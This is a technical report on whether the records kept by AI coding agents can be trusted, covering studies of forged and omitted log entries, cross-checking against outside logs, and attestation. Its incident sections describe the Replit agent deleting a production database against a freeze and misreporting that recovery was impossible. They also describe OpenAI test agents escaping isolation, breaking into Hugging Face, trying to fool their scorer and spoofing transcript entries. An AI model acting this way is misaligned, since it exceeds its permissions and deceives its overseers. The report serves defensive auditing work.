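Digitally signing the logging program wouldn't solve this, because a genuine program can still receive false input. WorkOS instead recommends comparing the events with the model provider's bill. If Dana's account used many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) but sent no events, a record is missing. This comparison wouldn't reveal the omission of event 6 alone, because it doesn't show whether a session that sent some events sent all of them.

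WorkOS would like model providers to sign a receipt for every turn so that its server could compare the receipts with the laptop's events. In August 2026 it reported that no vendor offered this. Such receipts would be good evidence that the model proposed a migration, but evidence that it ran would still have to come from the database.

### What happens when the harness is the only writer

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested how much a reader can establish from a record that only the harness wrote. They first audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex and Gemini CLI, mostly in versions from August 2026. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum that the framework computed itself, and the other thirteen had nothing of this kind.

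A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework with a fully checkable record. Two people rechecked some of the audit's other findings, but not this one. The audit covered only what the frameworks' own code provides, not records a customer could obtain from vendors' servers, such as OpenAI's compliance logs. It also left out Claude Code, whose source isn't public.

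The researchers then added a hash chain to the record kept by the coding agent aider and made aider falsify that record in 28 runs. In 14 runs, it left out one of the model's replies. In the other 14, it added a statement that the model had not written, saying that the agent had rerun the tests and they had all passed. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, as expected, because aider computed each hash after falsifying the entry.

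Records can have gaps even if nobody tampers with the software. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call per turn. When GPT-5.5 sent several at once or used an unsupported argument, SWE-agent rejected the reply and requested another, but saved neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs, the record lacked at least one tool call that the model had made. In total, 37 of 412 calls (9%) were missing.

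SWE-agent refused these replies, so the gaps mostly hide attempts rather than completed actions, but the attempts can still matter. Suppose the agent in the "billing" case had first proposed `--env production` together with a second command, and the harness had refused both. A reader would see only a later request for staging and might conclude that the agent had never tried to use production.

Among 365 unaltered records from five coding agents, the researchers found only 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. But the misleading records looked as complete and orderly as the others.

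### How well readers detect changes

Dai and colleagues also tested whether careful readers could make up for the missing second record. They copied 115 records and removed, changed or invented one passage in each copy. Three language models then judged the original and the altered copy in separate sessions. People did the same, giving three verdicts on each version.

| Reader | Altered copies it called altered | Unaltered records it called altered |
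|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found most of the alterations, but it also flagged two in five unaltered records as altered. The researchers deliberately made the changes hard to see, revising their method before the test until a strong model that saw both copies side by side chose the altered one only 57.5% of the time. The table therefore shows how well readers detect careful forgeries, and clumsy ones would probably be easier to find.

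Omissions were especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude did much better with the invented statement about the tests, rejecting all 14 records that contained it. A suspicious reader could notice that those records had no test output to support the statement. DeepSeek rejected 11 of the 14, the same number as for the honest ones, so it couldn't tell the two groups apart.

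With the record, the same models correctly identified the software fault in 74% to 91% of the main runs, compared with 17% or less from the final code alone. But they overestimated the share of their quotations that had support beyond the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points compared with a mechanical check. A team could easily trust a model's incident report because the diagnosis is correct, without noticing that much of the account relies on what the agent wrote.

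### Matching two records in both directions

Dai and colleagues next added a second record that the harness couldn't edit. A proxy outside the harness logged every request to the model and every reply, and another component logged each program that started and each file that changed. In the main test with GPT-5.5, the harness could reach the network only through the proxy.

To compare the two accounts, software divided them into units. A unit was one piece of text from the model, the arguments of one tool call or the output of one tool. The software then made two comparisons:

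- *From the outside record to the harness's record.* If a unit in the outside record is missing from the harness's record, the harness left it out.
- *From the harness's record to the outside record.* If a unit in the harness's record has no match outside, the harness invented or changed it.

Both comparisons are needed. Checking each entry in the outside record against the harness's record would catch a missing tool call, but not an invented statement that the tests had passed. Catching the invented statement requires checking the harness's entries against the outside record, which on its own would miss the omitted tool call.

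The software matches text by fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Each record format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines of code to divide it into units. It may also need exemptions, because some genuine text has no match outside the record. For example, the final tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the log of model traffic can't contain it. The agent cline shortens some long outputs before sending them, but its own record keeps the full text.

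A forger can hide alterations in the exempt parts of a record. Dai and colleagues define exemptions by the record's structure, never by its wording, because a forger could copy an exempt phrase. One of the alterations they still missed changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in an exempt final output. In the "billing" case, a harness could falsify event 4 in the same way if the tests were the last command in a session.

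The table shows results for records the researchers had not used to write the rules. The last column counts unaltered records in which the software wrongly reported an invented or changed unit.

| Runs | Inventions found | Changes found | Omissions found | All alterations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, five record formats | 38 of 43 | 28 of 28 | 43 of 44 | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
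| GPT-5.5, three formats | 19 of 19 | 16 of 17 | 29 of 30 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, two formats added later | 21 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 21 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The single false alarm in the DeepSeek runs makes the method look better than it was, because the researchers added some exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the software raised false alarms on 37 of the 115 unaltered records.

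The first GPT-5.5 test is more convincing because the researchers fixed all the rules and exemptions before the runs began. The software wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. In 15 of them, it correctly reported tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped. A rule that never flags anything would also produce no false flags, so the researchers compared records with the outside record of a different task, and the software flagged all 199 records in the test.

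The original script found only 3 of the 8 omissions in records from the agent opencode because it couldn't read the exported database format properly. The researchers later corrected how it read the format and found all 8. The last row uses the corrected result. With the original script, its total would be 47 of 56.

### Attempts to defeat the comparison

A harness with access to the rules might write something false that they don't catch. Dai and colleagues gave DeepSeek the rules, the exemptions and the outside record, and asked it to add something invented to each of 100 records. The software caught all 65 attempts that used newly written text. The other 35 reused a genuine passage from the same record, and all of them passed because the software checked only whether the passage occurred somewhere in the outside record.

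In the "billing" case, the genuine test result "212 passed" from event 4 could appear again after a later edit, as if the agent had tested the new version. A stricter rule lets each outside unit account for only one unit in the harness's record. After a one-line repair, this rule caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered cline records.

A false result is harder to detect when the harness also gives it to the model. In another experiment, the researchers changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the harness's record. The log of model traffic then contained the same false result as the harness's record, so comparing the two couldn't reveal the change. The operating system's log still contained the test program's exit code, which showed a failure. Of 14 runs, 11 had a failed result to change, and the exit code revealed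 the change in all 11. Checking the exit code raised no false alarms in 14 control runs.

This experiment shows why one outside log may not be enough. The model provider can confirm what the harness told the model, while the operating system can show whether the program returned a failure. For event 6, even an exit code wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the migration succeeded on the wrong database.

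The comparison adds little overhead. The proxy added a median of about 1.2 milliseconds per call. In principle, the outside record needed 1.08 times as much storage as the harness's record. The version the researchers built needed 2.78 times as much, and it kept repeated copies of files that two harnesses rewrote at every step.

The experiments covered five coding agents and fourteen tasks, with one operator and runs of at most seven minutes. The agents were isolated and had no production database to reach. The results are good evidence that two-way matching can find false and missing messages, but a team would have to test it on longer work and on actions outside the sandbox.

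### Applying the method to event 6

In the hypothetical production migration, the second writer should be at the database. Suppose the only route to production is through a gateway that logs the run ID, the database and a hash of the statements. Comparing the gateway's log with the agent's ledger could produce four results.

| Gateway's log | Agent's ledger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Run r-142-1 reached db-prod at 10:05:13 | Entries e-067 and e-068 give db-prod | The records agree on the target |
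| Run r-142-1 reached db-prod at 10:05:13 | No entry | The ledger omits event 6 |
| Run r-142-1 reached db-prod at 10:05:13 | Entries e-067 and e-068 give db-staging | The ledger gives the wrong target |
| No connection | Entries e-067 and e-068 give db-prod | The entries are false, the gateway lost a record, or the agent took another route |

Agreement on the target doesn't mean that Dana approved it. The reader still has to compare the connection with the grant or approval.

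The two logs also need a common identifier, because a matching time is weak evidence when several agents are running migrations. According to Anthropic, Claude Code passes a trace ID to every shell command through the `TRACEPARENT` variable when tracing is on. A migration program that reads this variable can report its database connection under the same ID. The program needs its own telemetry settings because Claude Code doesn't pass on its export destination.

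A program could also report another run's ID. It is safer for the gateway to issue each run its own database login and add the run ID itself. If Dana's agent and the agent working on issue 150 had different logins, neither could place its migration in the other's record by changing a variable.

Teams will probably need exemptions here too. For example, the gateway might record an automatic connection test every minute that doesn't belong in the agent's ledger. The team should limit the exemption to the monitoring system's own login and the exact test statement. If it exempted all short connections, a quick but destructive command could go unnoticed.

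The team should compare the two logs often enough that neither expires first. If a log is kept for 30 days, a nightly check would leave ample time to investigate a mismatch. For a production migration, the team could compare the logs within minutes and stop the agent if the gateway log contains a connection with no matching entry.

### What a second record cannot settle

A missing entry in the gateway's log is informative only if the agent has no other route to production. If `config/local.env` contains the production password and the network allows direct connections, the agent can bypass the gateway. Neither log would then show the migration. Dai and colleagues could block every route except their proxy, but a coding agent in normal use may need a package server, a code host and several internal services. The team has to block direct access to production or collect records from every route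 to it.

The two writers also need to be independent in practice. An administrator who can edit both the harness's ledger and the gateway's log can make them match. Putting the two records under separate departments makes this harder for one employee, but a customer might reasonably suspect that the company's management could direct both departments.

The model provider can help with such a dispute if it concerns model calls. In the main GPT-5.5 test, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls, and every one matched their own log exactly. For two agents added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls, all of which matched. A company that plans to rely on a provider's records should therefore retrieve them early and check that none are missing.

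Shared accounts are a different problem, because both records can be accurate without identifying the person or agent responsible. In their constructed case, where an email was missing from the agent's log, Zhao and colleagues suggest having the gateway record which client program sent each message. Recording the client program would also help with event 6 if Dana and the agent shared a database login. Claude Tag works in shared channels under the organisation's identity, and Anthropic warns that the user fields in its telemetry don't reliably show who gave Claude the task.

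Some facts are missing from every available record. The gateway may store the statement that changed the invoices but not the old amounts. The database may record the new amounts without showing which customers had received a wrong bill. No technical log would contain a spoken conversation in which Dana agreed to use production. If that conversation matters, an investigator has to ask the people involved and treat their answers as testimony.

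Both writers can also lose records at the same time. A network failure could stop the harness's telemetry and the gateway's export together, and the surviving logs might still match. If each writer numbered its entries and sent a regular signal, the team could tell that it lacks evidence for a period, although not what happened in it.

### Hardware attestation and TRACE

Someone could also replace the recorder with a modified version that leaves out certain events. *Hardware attestation* addresses this risk. A processor measures the software that starts in a protected environment, usually by computing a hash, and signs the result with a key that the software can't read. If the signature is valid and the measurement matches the hash of the approved recorder, a customer has good evidence that the approved version started in that environment.

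TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification that applies this idea to agents. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the security company OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation announced that it would oversee the specification as a vendor-neutral body.

TRACE combines existing standards for attestation with SCITT, the IETF's design for public logs of signed statements. Its record connects the agent's environment and software with the policies that applied, the types of data involved and the tools the agent used. TRACE also uses an AMD technology that encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the cloud provider's administrators can't read it. This could protect a recorder's signing keys from someone who runs the host machine, even if that person takes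 a snapshot of the memory.

An attested recorder can prove only what reaches it and what its code preserves. According to the magazine, OPAQUE's chief executive said that if TRACE were widely used, people could limit what agents may do and also "prove what they actually did", but the second half of this claim is too strong. If a company attested an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, the attestation could be valid while the record still lacked the replies that SWE-agent refused. If the agent in the "billing" case sent event 6 through a service outside the protected environment, the recorder might never receive it.

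The measurement also has to include the settings that affect recording. A customer who checked only the program's hash wouldn't notice if the correct logging program started with telemetry turned off or with a rule that excludes database connections. A correct measurement at the start may not reveal a later change, so the customer also needs to know when the system measures again and what happens if that measurement fails.

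The magazine also reports nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE's reference library in its first ten weeks. That shows interest from developers, but automated builds can download the same package many times, and the count doesn't measure how many organisations use TRACE or how complete their records are.

For Dana's company, attestation would be most useful at the database gateway. The customer could verify that the gateway ran the agreed recording software and that its signing key stayed inside the protected environment. The company would still have to show that production accepted connections only from that gateway, for example by letting an outside auditor inspect the network rules and try to connect directly.

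## What the records showed in real incidents

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a development platform company. Although he had told the agent to change nothing without permission, it ran a command that wiped the production database, as he reported on X with screenshots of the conversation. When he asked about recovery, the agent wrote that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

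The public record is mostly a conversation and one user's description of it. The agent's account was right about the command but wrong about the recovery, and a reader could not have told from its wording which part to believe. Only the attempted restore revealed the error. Without Replit's server logs, an outsider also has to rely on Lemkin's account of what the database contained before the deletion and after the restore.

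Two ledger fields would probably have helped, though this is an inference. A reference to the latest backup, with the date of its last successful test, would have removed the need to rely on the agent's opinion about recovery. An entry for the freeze, with its exact wording and start time, would have shown whether the command broke it. Neither would have prevented the deletion, because the agent had write access to production. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing an automatic separation of development and production databases, which addresses that cause directly.

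### Who recorded the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a platform where AI developers publish models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of its production systems. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities, and were supposed to have no contact with each other or the internet. They got around both restrictions through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

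Three investigations drew on different records. Hugging Face examined its own systems and a sandbox that the agents had taken over at another company's customer and used as a base. OpenAI examined its research systems and published the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on material that OpenAI gave the three investigators. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

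| Record | What wrote it | What it helped to settle | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs from the outside sandbox | Software on a machine the agents controlled | Which commands the agents ran from there | Anything in the logs that nobody recovered |
| Hugging Face's platform logs | Hugging Face's systems | Which servers and data the agents reached | Whose agents they were |
| Message board in Artifactory | The agents themselves | What they shared and how they divided the work | Whether they had altered it before OpenAI copied it |
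| Agent transcripts | OpenAI's test software | Tool calls and reasoning of each agent | Exact times, some missing activity and some commands that really ran |

The independent investigators read OpenAI's records but kept no activity records of their own. They couldn't query OpenAI's systems directly, but they could request more data. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They state that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

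### What the 17,600 actions include

Press reports often give the size of the attack as 17,600 actions, a figure from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the passage, which reports about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face's animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130) add up to the same number. All these pages depend on one reconstruction, so their agreement confirms the figure but doesn't show that the underlying record is complete.

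The record of the Hugging Face intrusion is almost certainly incomplete. According to the passage that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face retrieved only "some of the agent logs" from the outside sandbox while it was stopping the intrusion, then matched them with its own logs. The first public notice, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, had described more than 17,000 events as "the full attacker action log". Hugging Face also deciphered most, but not all, of the encrypted material the agents had sent, so part of what it recovered is still unreadable.

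OpenAI dates the first execution of the agents' code in that sandbox to 08:30 on 9 July, six hours after the first action that Hugging Face counted. Hugging Face mapped the logs to evaluation submissions as well as shell commands, so the earliest entries may be submissions made before the takeover.

Other investigators counted different things. HiddenLayer, a security company, based its *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* on more than 500 items the agents left in public repositories. Wijk and colleagues counted messages and agents.

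| Count | Source | One unit is | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,613 | Hugging Face | An action recovered from logs | 9 to 13 July, with only some of the sandbox logs |
| Over 500 | HiddenLayer | An item the agents left in public | Public repositories only |
| About 1.2 million | Wijk and colleagues | A directory or file name that served as a message or part of one | One message board, with entries up to 19 July |
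| Over 70,000 | Wijk and colleagues | A complete message or file | The same board, 8 to 13 July |
| About 1,200 | Wijk and colleagues | An agent that took part in the board | The same board and dates |
| About 700 | Wijk and colleagues | An agent that joined the attack | The same board and dates |
| 41 | OpenAI | A Hugging Face server process on which agents ran code | 10 to 13 July |

The 1.2 million and 70,000 figures differ because the agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of board entries. The investigators reassembled these entries into about 6,000 files. There were also about 63,000 ordinary messages. The rest of the 70,000 is the investigators' estimate for entries they hadn't classified.

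Dividing 17,613 actions by 700 agents does not show that each agent performed about 25, because the sandbox logs are incomplete, the agents also used other routes, and much of the work on the message board had nothing to do with Hugging Face.

### Why the agents did it

Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents already believed that their tasks were impossible and so had no solutions to steal.

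The third explanation has the best support because it uses evidence that the action logs lack. Commands and connections would have looked much the same under either motive, so the action logs alone couldn't have shown which it was. The explanation still rests on generated text, and on passages that other AI models selected from transcripts too long for people to read.

### Connecting two investigations

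Hugging Face's records could not identify the attacker. On 16 July, it announced an attack by autonomous agents and wrote that it did not know which model had driven them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. (According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the contact was on 16 July. Willison was summarising OpenAI's conference talk, and the later written report gives the 17th.)

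On 19 July, an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to investigate agents that were breaking into its infrastructure. That activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating it on 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files in an outside storage account and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two that its own investigation had identified as stolen. Its findings also included OpenAI's Artifactory address and the same storage account. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that OpenAI publicly named its models on 21 July, five days after the first disclosure.

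The match depended on exact values that both companies had recorded independently. An identical credential fits far fewer incidents than a description such as "an agent used stolen credentials".

OpenAI's event table gives times to the minute for many requests that agents sent through Artifactory, so some record of them must have survived. If OpenAI had searched those records for Hugging Face's addresses on 17 July, it might have found the connection three days earlier. This is an inference that assumes the records were searchable at that point. Recording the resolved destination and run ID of every outgoing request would have made the search simple. The intrusion had already ended by 17 July, so an earlier match would have shortened the period of uncertainty but not prevented the break-in.

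### Records within the agents' reach

The message board was useful evidence because the agents had written their plans on it, but they later controlled the system that held it. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had administrator rights on the machines that ran Artifactory and could have edited or deleted messages relatively easily. Wijk and colleagues found failed attempts to do so but no successful ones. They consider significant tampering unlikely but can't rule it out, partly because they had no transcripts from the agents that broke into those machines.

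Sending a daily checkpoint of the board to a machine the agents couldn't reach would have let the investigators test this instead of estimating it. That is also an inference, and it assumes someone knew in advance that the board was worth recording.

The board also didn't reliably identify which agent wrote each message. The agents chose their own names, and before 5 July OpenAI had given many workloads the same Artifactory credential. Wijk and colleagues therefore had to trace messages back to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Giving each run a separate login, so that Artifactory could assign it a run ID, would probably have saved much of that work.

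The investigators also used this tracing to test whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set of transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant board activity, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it. Some transcripts were cut short, and an agent's recent history could disappear when its container reset. Sending each entry to another machine immediately, with a sequence number, would have kept the history from before a reset. Because the test started from messages on the board, it couldn't reveal messages missing from the board.

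The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no time for each action, and OpenAI told the investigators it couldn't reconstruct the action times within its time and computing limits. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against the exact times of 20 tool calls. A timestamp in each event record would have made the estimates unnecessary.

More seriously, some transcripts contained false tool calls. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to make a forbidden solution look legitimate. Some replaced part of the software that ran their commands, so that the transcript could show one command while a different one ran. In one test, the transcript contained `echo REAL; sleep`, which should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

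Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). All these cases were small, obvious tests, and the preparations remained visible in the transcripts. The true number is probably higher, because their search missed at least one agent that they knew had done it. They found no sign that an agent had succeeded in rewriting its earlier history.

OpenAI's report states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. This claim is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, which OpenAI itself supplied. OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs, or only attempts to edit entries after the fact. The independent report is more convincing on whether false tool calls reached a stored transcript, because it gives the command and the output.

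A second record of the programs that actually ran would have exposed the substitution, but the recorder would have had to run outside the virtual machine around the agents' container. OpenAI reports that agents gained full control of that machine on 9 July, so they could have tampered with a process log inside it. This is an inference from the two reports, and no one has tested such a recorder against these agents.

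### How long the reading took

Hugging Face reported that AI models helped it analyse its log in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, so it also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider. The detailed timeline appeared 11 days after the first disclosure.

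Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They too ran into filters until OpenAI gave them access without the cybersecurity filters. They used an estimated $400,000 worth of model time, and their analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. Their report and OpenAI's both appeared on 26 August, more than five weeks after the two companies had connected their investigations.

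The first visit also shows how the selection of records can limit an inquiry. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search favours agents whose behaviour matches what is already known about the incident. For the third visit, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, selected because they mentioned the message board. This gave a much broader view, although an agent that never used the main board would still be missing.

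Having the records didn't guarantee an accurate reading of them. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model used for the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that had taken part in the attack, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but aren't confident that they would have.

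According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that tracing such behaviour back to its causes in training could take weeks or months. In the meantime, organisations have to publish what they know and correct it later. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI updated its description of the incident, for example by reporting limited use of four accounts on outside services, and argues that the failure would be to change such claims silently. Dated corrections preserve a record of what an organisation believed at each point.

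### Missing or merely unread?

OpenAI discovered its agents' role in the attack on 20 July, but it had evidence of similar behaviour weeks earlier. Its report gives this sequence:

- *12 May.* An agent in a training run posted the first request on an earlier message board in Artifactory.
- *Around 26 May.* An internal team saw an agent use the board and saw agents reach the internet without permission.
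- *27 June.* A monitoring tool raised an alert about network scanning. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop.
- *5 July.* After Artifactory failed under heavy use, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, preserved its storage and prepared a repaired version.
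- *7 July.* Cybersecurity tests resumed. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again and started the new board.

The records existed, and people had read some of them. They had read the alert of 27 June and understood much of it, but what they learned had not reached the leaders responsible for incident response. According to OpenAI, those leaders did not know on 5 and 6 July that the board existed or why the agents' communication mattered.

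Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's chronology supports Axios' conclusion for at least 27 June, when the test continued after responders had identified both it and the board.

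Other evidence did go unread until after the incident. OpenAI then reviewed millions of past runs and found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels during training, and that training had then reinforced the habit. In one of the training runs behind the main model, the more serious kind of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. The reasoning text that contained this evidence already existed, but OpenAI had been monitoring such text mainly in its internal coding work, and much less in research tests and training.

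More detail about the agents' commands would therefore have added little. A record of the human decision on 27 June would, by inference, have been more useful: who reviewed the alert, what they knew about the board, why they let the test continue, whom they told, and what would make them reconsider. If the responders on 5 July could have found that entry by searching for the name of the test or the Artifactory server, they would have had a reason to treat the two events as one problem, though they might still have allowed the tests to resume.

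OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying behaviour, and severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. But OpenAI had already studied this incident, so the claim is weak evidence about how the monitoring would handle unfamiliar behaviour, or how many false alarms the same people would have to review.

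A ledger would not have fixed the vulnerabilities in Artifactory or in Hugging Face's data processing, or removed the working credentials that agents found on the public internet. The clearest opportunity to avoid the harm was probably the decision on 27 June or the decision to resume testing on 7 July. A better record could have informed those decisions, but someone would still have had to stop the tests.

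## Secrets, retention and what the rules require

Hugging Face's record of the July intrusion contained stolen credentials, and the company avoided passing them to an outside provider by analysing the record on its own machines. A ledger of ordinary coding work can be just as sensitive. In the invented "billing" case, the agent might print `config/local.env` while looking for a fault, which would put the database password in the tool output. A failing test might print a real customer's name and address. Prompts and edited files contain the company's confidential code. An investigator may need some of this material later, but anyone who copies the ledger gets all of it.

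Passwords are the easiest part of the problem, because an investigator rarely needs the password itself, only which login the migration used. Kodathala's aiAuthZ gateway can keep passwords on its own machine and insert them only after it has authorised the call, so the agent's command contains only the password's name. If a password gets into the ledger anyway, the team should replace the password at once and not just delete the entry, since somebody may already have copied it. The same applies to commits, because a ref that preserves the agent's intermediate commits for later readers also preserves any password the agent committed by mistake.

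### Redaction, hashing and encryption

Personal data and code are harder to handle because they may be the evidence. The table compares four ways to protect a value in a ledger. A keyed hash is computed from the value and a secret key, as are the authentication codes that protect log entries.

| Method | Who can recover the value | What a reader can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Nobody, from the ledger | See that the software removed something | The filter misses values it doesn't recognise, and may remove ones that matter |
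| Plain hash | Anyone who can guess it | Check a copy kept elsewhere, and see where the same value recurs | Short or predictable values are easy to guess |
| Keyed hash | Anyone who has the key and can guess the value | See where the same value recurs | A stolen key makes guessing possible again |
| Encryption | Anyone who has the key | Read the value after receiving the key | Losing the key destroys the evidence, and a stolen key exposes it |

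The software has to redact a secret before it computes the entry's hash, because changing the entry later would break the chain. It also has to detect the secret, and a filter that looks for `password=` will miss a password that the agent passes to a program without a label.

Keyed hashes work well for identifiers. If the ledger replaces each customer number with a keyed hash, an investigator can see that the agent read the same customer's invoices at two points in the run without learning who the customer is. But that link still reveals information. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data that the company can connect to a person using a key are still personal data. Using a different key for each month or each purpose limits how far anyone can follow one customer through the ledger.

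Encryption is usually the best choice for file contents, prompts and command output because it's the only one of the four methods that lets an authorised reader recover the original from the ledger's own data.

### Reversing a plain hash by guessing

Nobody can feasibly calculate backwards from a SHA-256 hash to an unknown input. But anyone can hash likely inputs and compare the results. Suppose the agent in the "billing" case had tested a login page with a customer's four-digit PIN, and the ledger contained only the PIN's hash. This short Python program tries every possible PIN:

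```python
import hashlib

target = ("03ac674216f3e15c761ee1a5e255f067"
          "953623c8b388b4459e13f978d7c846f4")

for n in range(10_000):
    guess = f"{n:04d}"
    if hashlib.sha256(guess.encode()).hexdigest() == target:
        print(guess)
```

The program prints 1234, the 1,235th candidate, in a fraction of a second on a laptop. A hash function designed to be slow would not help much, because even if each attempt took a second, the program could try all 10,000 PINs in less than three hours.

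Longer values can be just as easy to find if there are few plausible ones. For an email address, a dishonest employee could try every address on the customer list. But a random 256-bit key has too many possible values for anyone to guess.

Sharif's draft audit-trail format uses plain hashes in place of inputs and outputs, and offers an optional "content fingerprint", a hash of the full content before any redaction. Sharif writes that nobody can reverse this fingerprint to recover the original data. This is reasonable for a long, unpredictable text, but not for a standard command in which only a customer number varies. Sharif doesn't seem to regard hashing as complete protection either, given the draft's instruction that organisations identify records that contain personal data "even in hashed form".

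Adding a long random value to the content before hashing prevents an attacker from guessing the content and checking the guess against the hash, provided the attacker can't read that value. A ledger can store the value inside the encrypted content, so that it becomes unreadable if the company destroys the key.

### Deleting content without breaking the chain

If somebody removes a customer's address from an entry in a hash chain, the entry's hash changes and the ledger fails its check. The usual solution is to divide each entry into two parts. The *event record* contains the few fields that have to last, and the *payload* contains the sensitive content. Only the event record goes into the chain. For an event i, the software would work as follows:

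1. It generates a new random key kᵢ.
2. It encrypts the payload with kᵢ, which gives the ciphertext cᵢ, and stores cᵢ outside the chain.
3. It puts H(cᵢ) and H(kᵢ) into the event record rᵢ.
4. It extends the chain as before, with hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ).

H(cᵢ) is a *commitment*, meaning that the company can't later replace the ciphertext without causing a mismatch. H(kᵢ) is necessary because some common encryption methods, including the AES-GCM that aiAuthZ uses, let a dishonest writer construct one ciphertext that decrypts to two different texts under two different keys. Only one of those keys will match the hash in the event record. Because the key is random, its hash doesn't help an attacker guess it.

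To delete the payload, the company destroys every copy of kᵢ, removes cᵢ and adds a new entry that records the deletion. It doesn't change rᵢ, so every hash in the chain remains valid.

Suppose the full test output from event 4 contained a real customer's address, because somebody had copied an invoice into the test data. The record of event 4 refers to that output by the hash 88e1.... If this is the hash of the encrypted output, the deletion could look like this:

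```
event:              payload deleted
entry:              e-214
refers to:          e-058 (event 4, full test output)
encrypted payload:  hash 88e1...
reason:             erasure request, ticket P-31
decided by:         data protection officer
open disputes:      checked, none need this payload
key destroyed:      2026-09-30 14:10:22 UTC
last key backup:    expires 2026-10-30
```

The entry gives a ticket number instead of the customer's name, because the name would put back the personal data the company had just removed. The last line matters because a key in a backup can still decrypt a copy of the ciphertext, so the deletion is incomplete until 30 October.

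A later reader can still see the count of 212 passed tests in the event record, but can no longer check it against the output. Deletion therefore has to be controlled. Otherwise, any administrator could hide evidence by destroying the payload of event 6 and giving "privacy" as the reason.

### How three designs handle deletion

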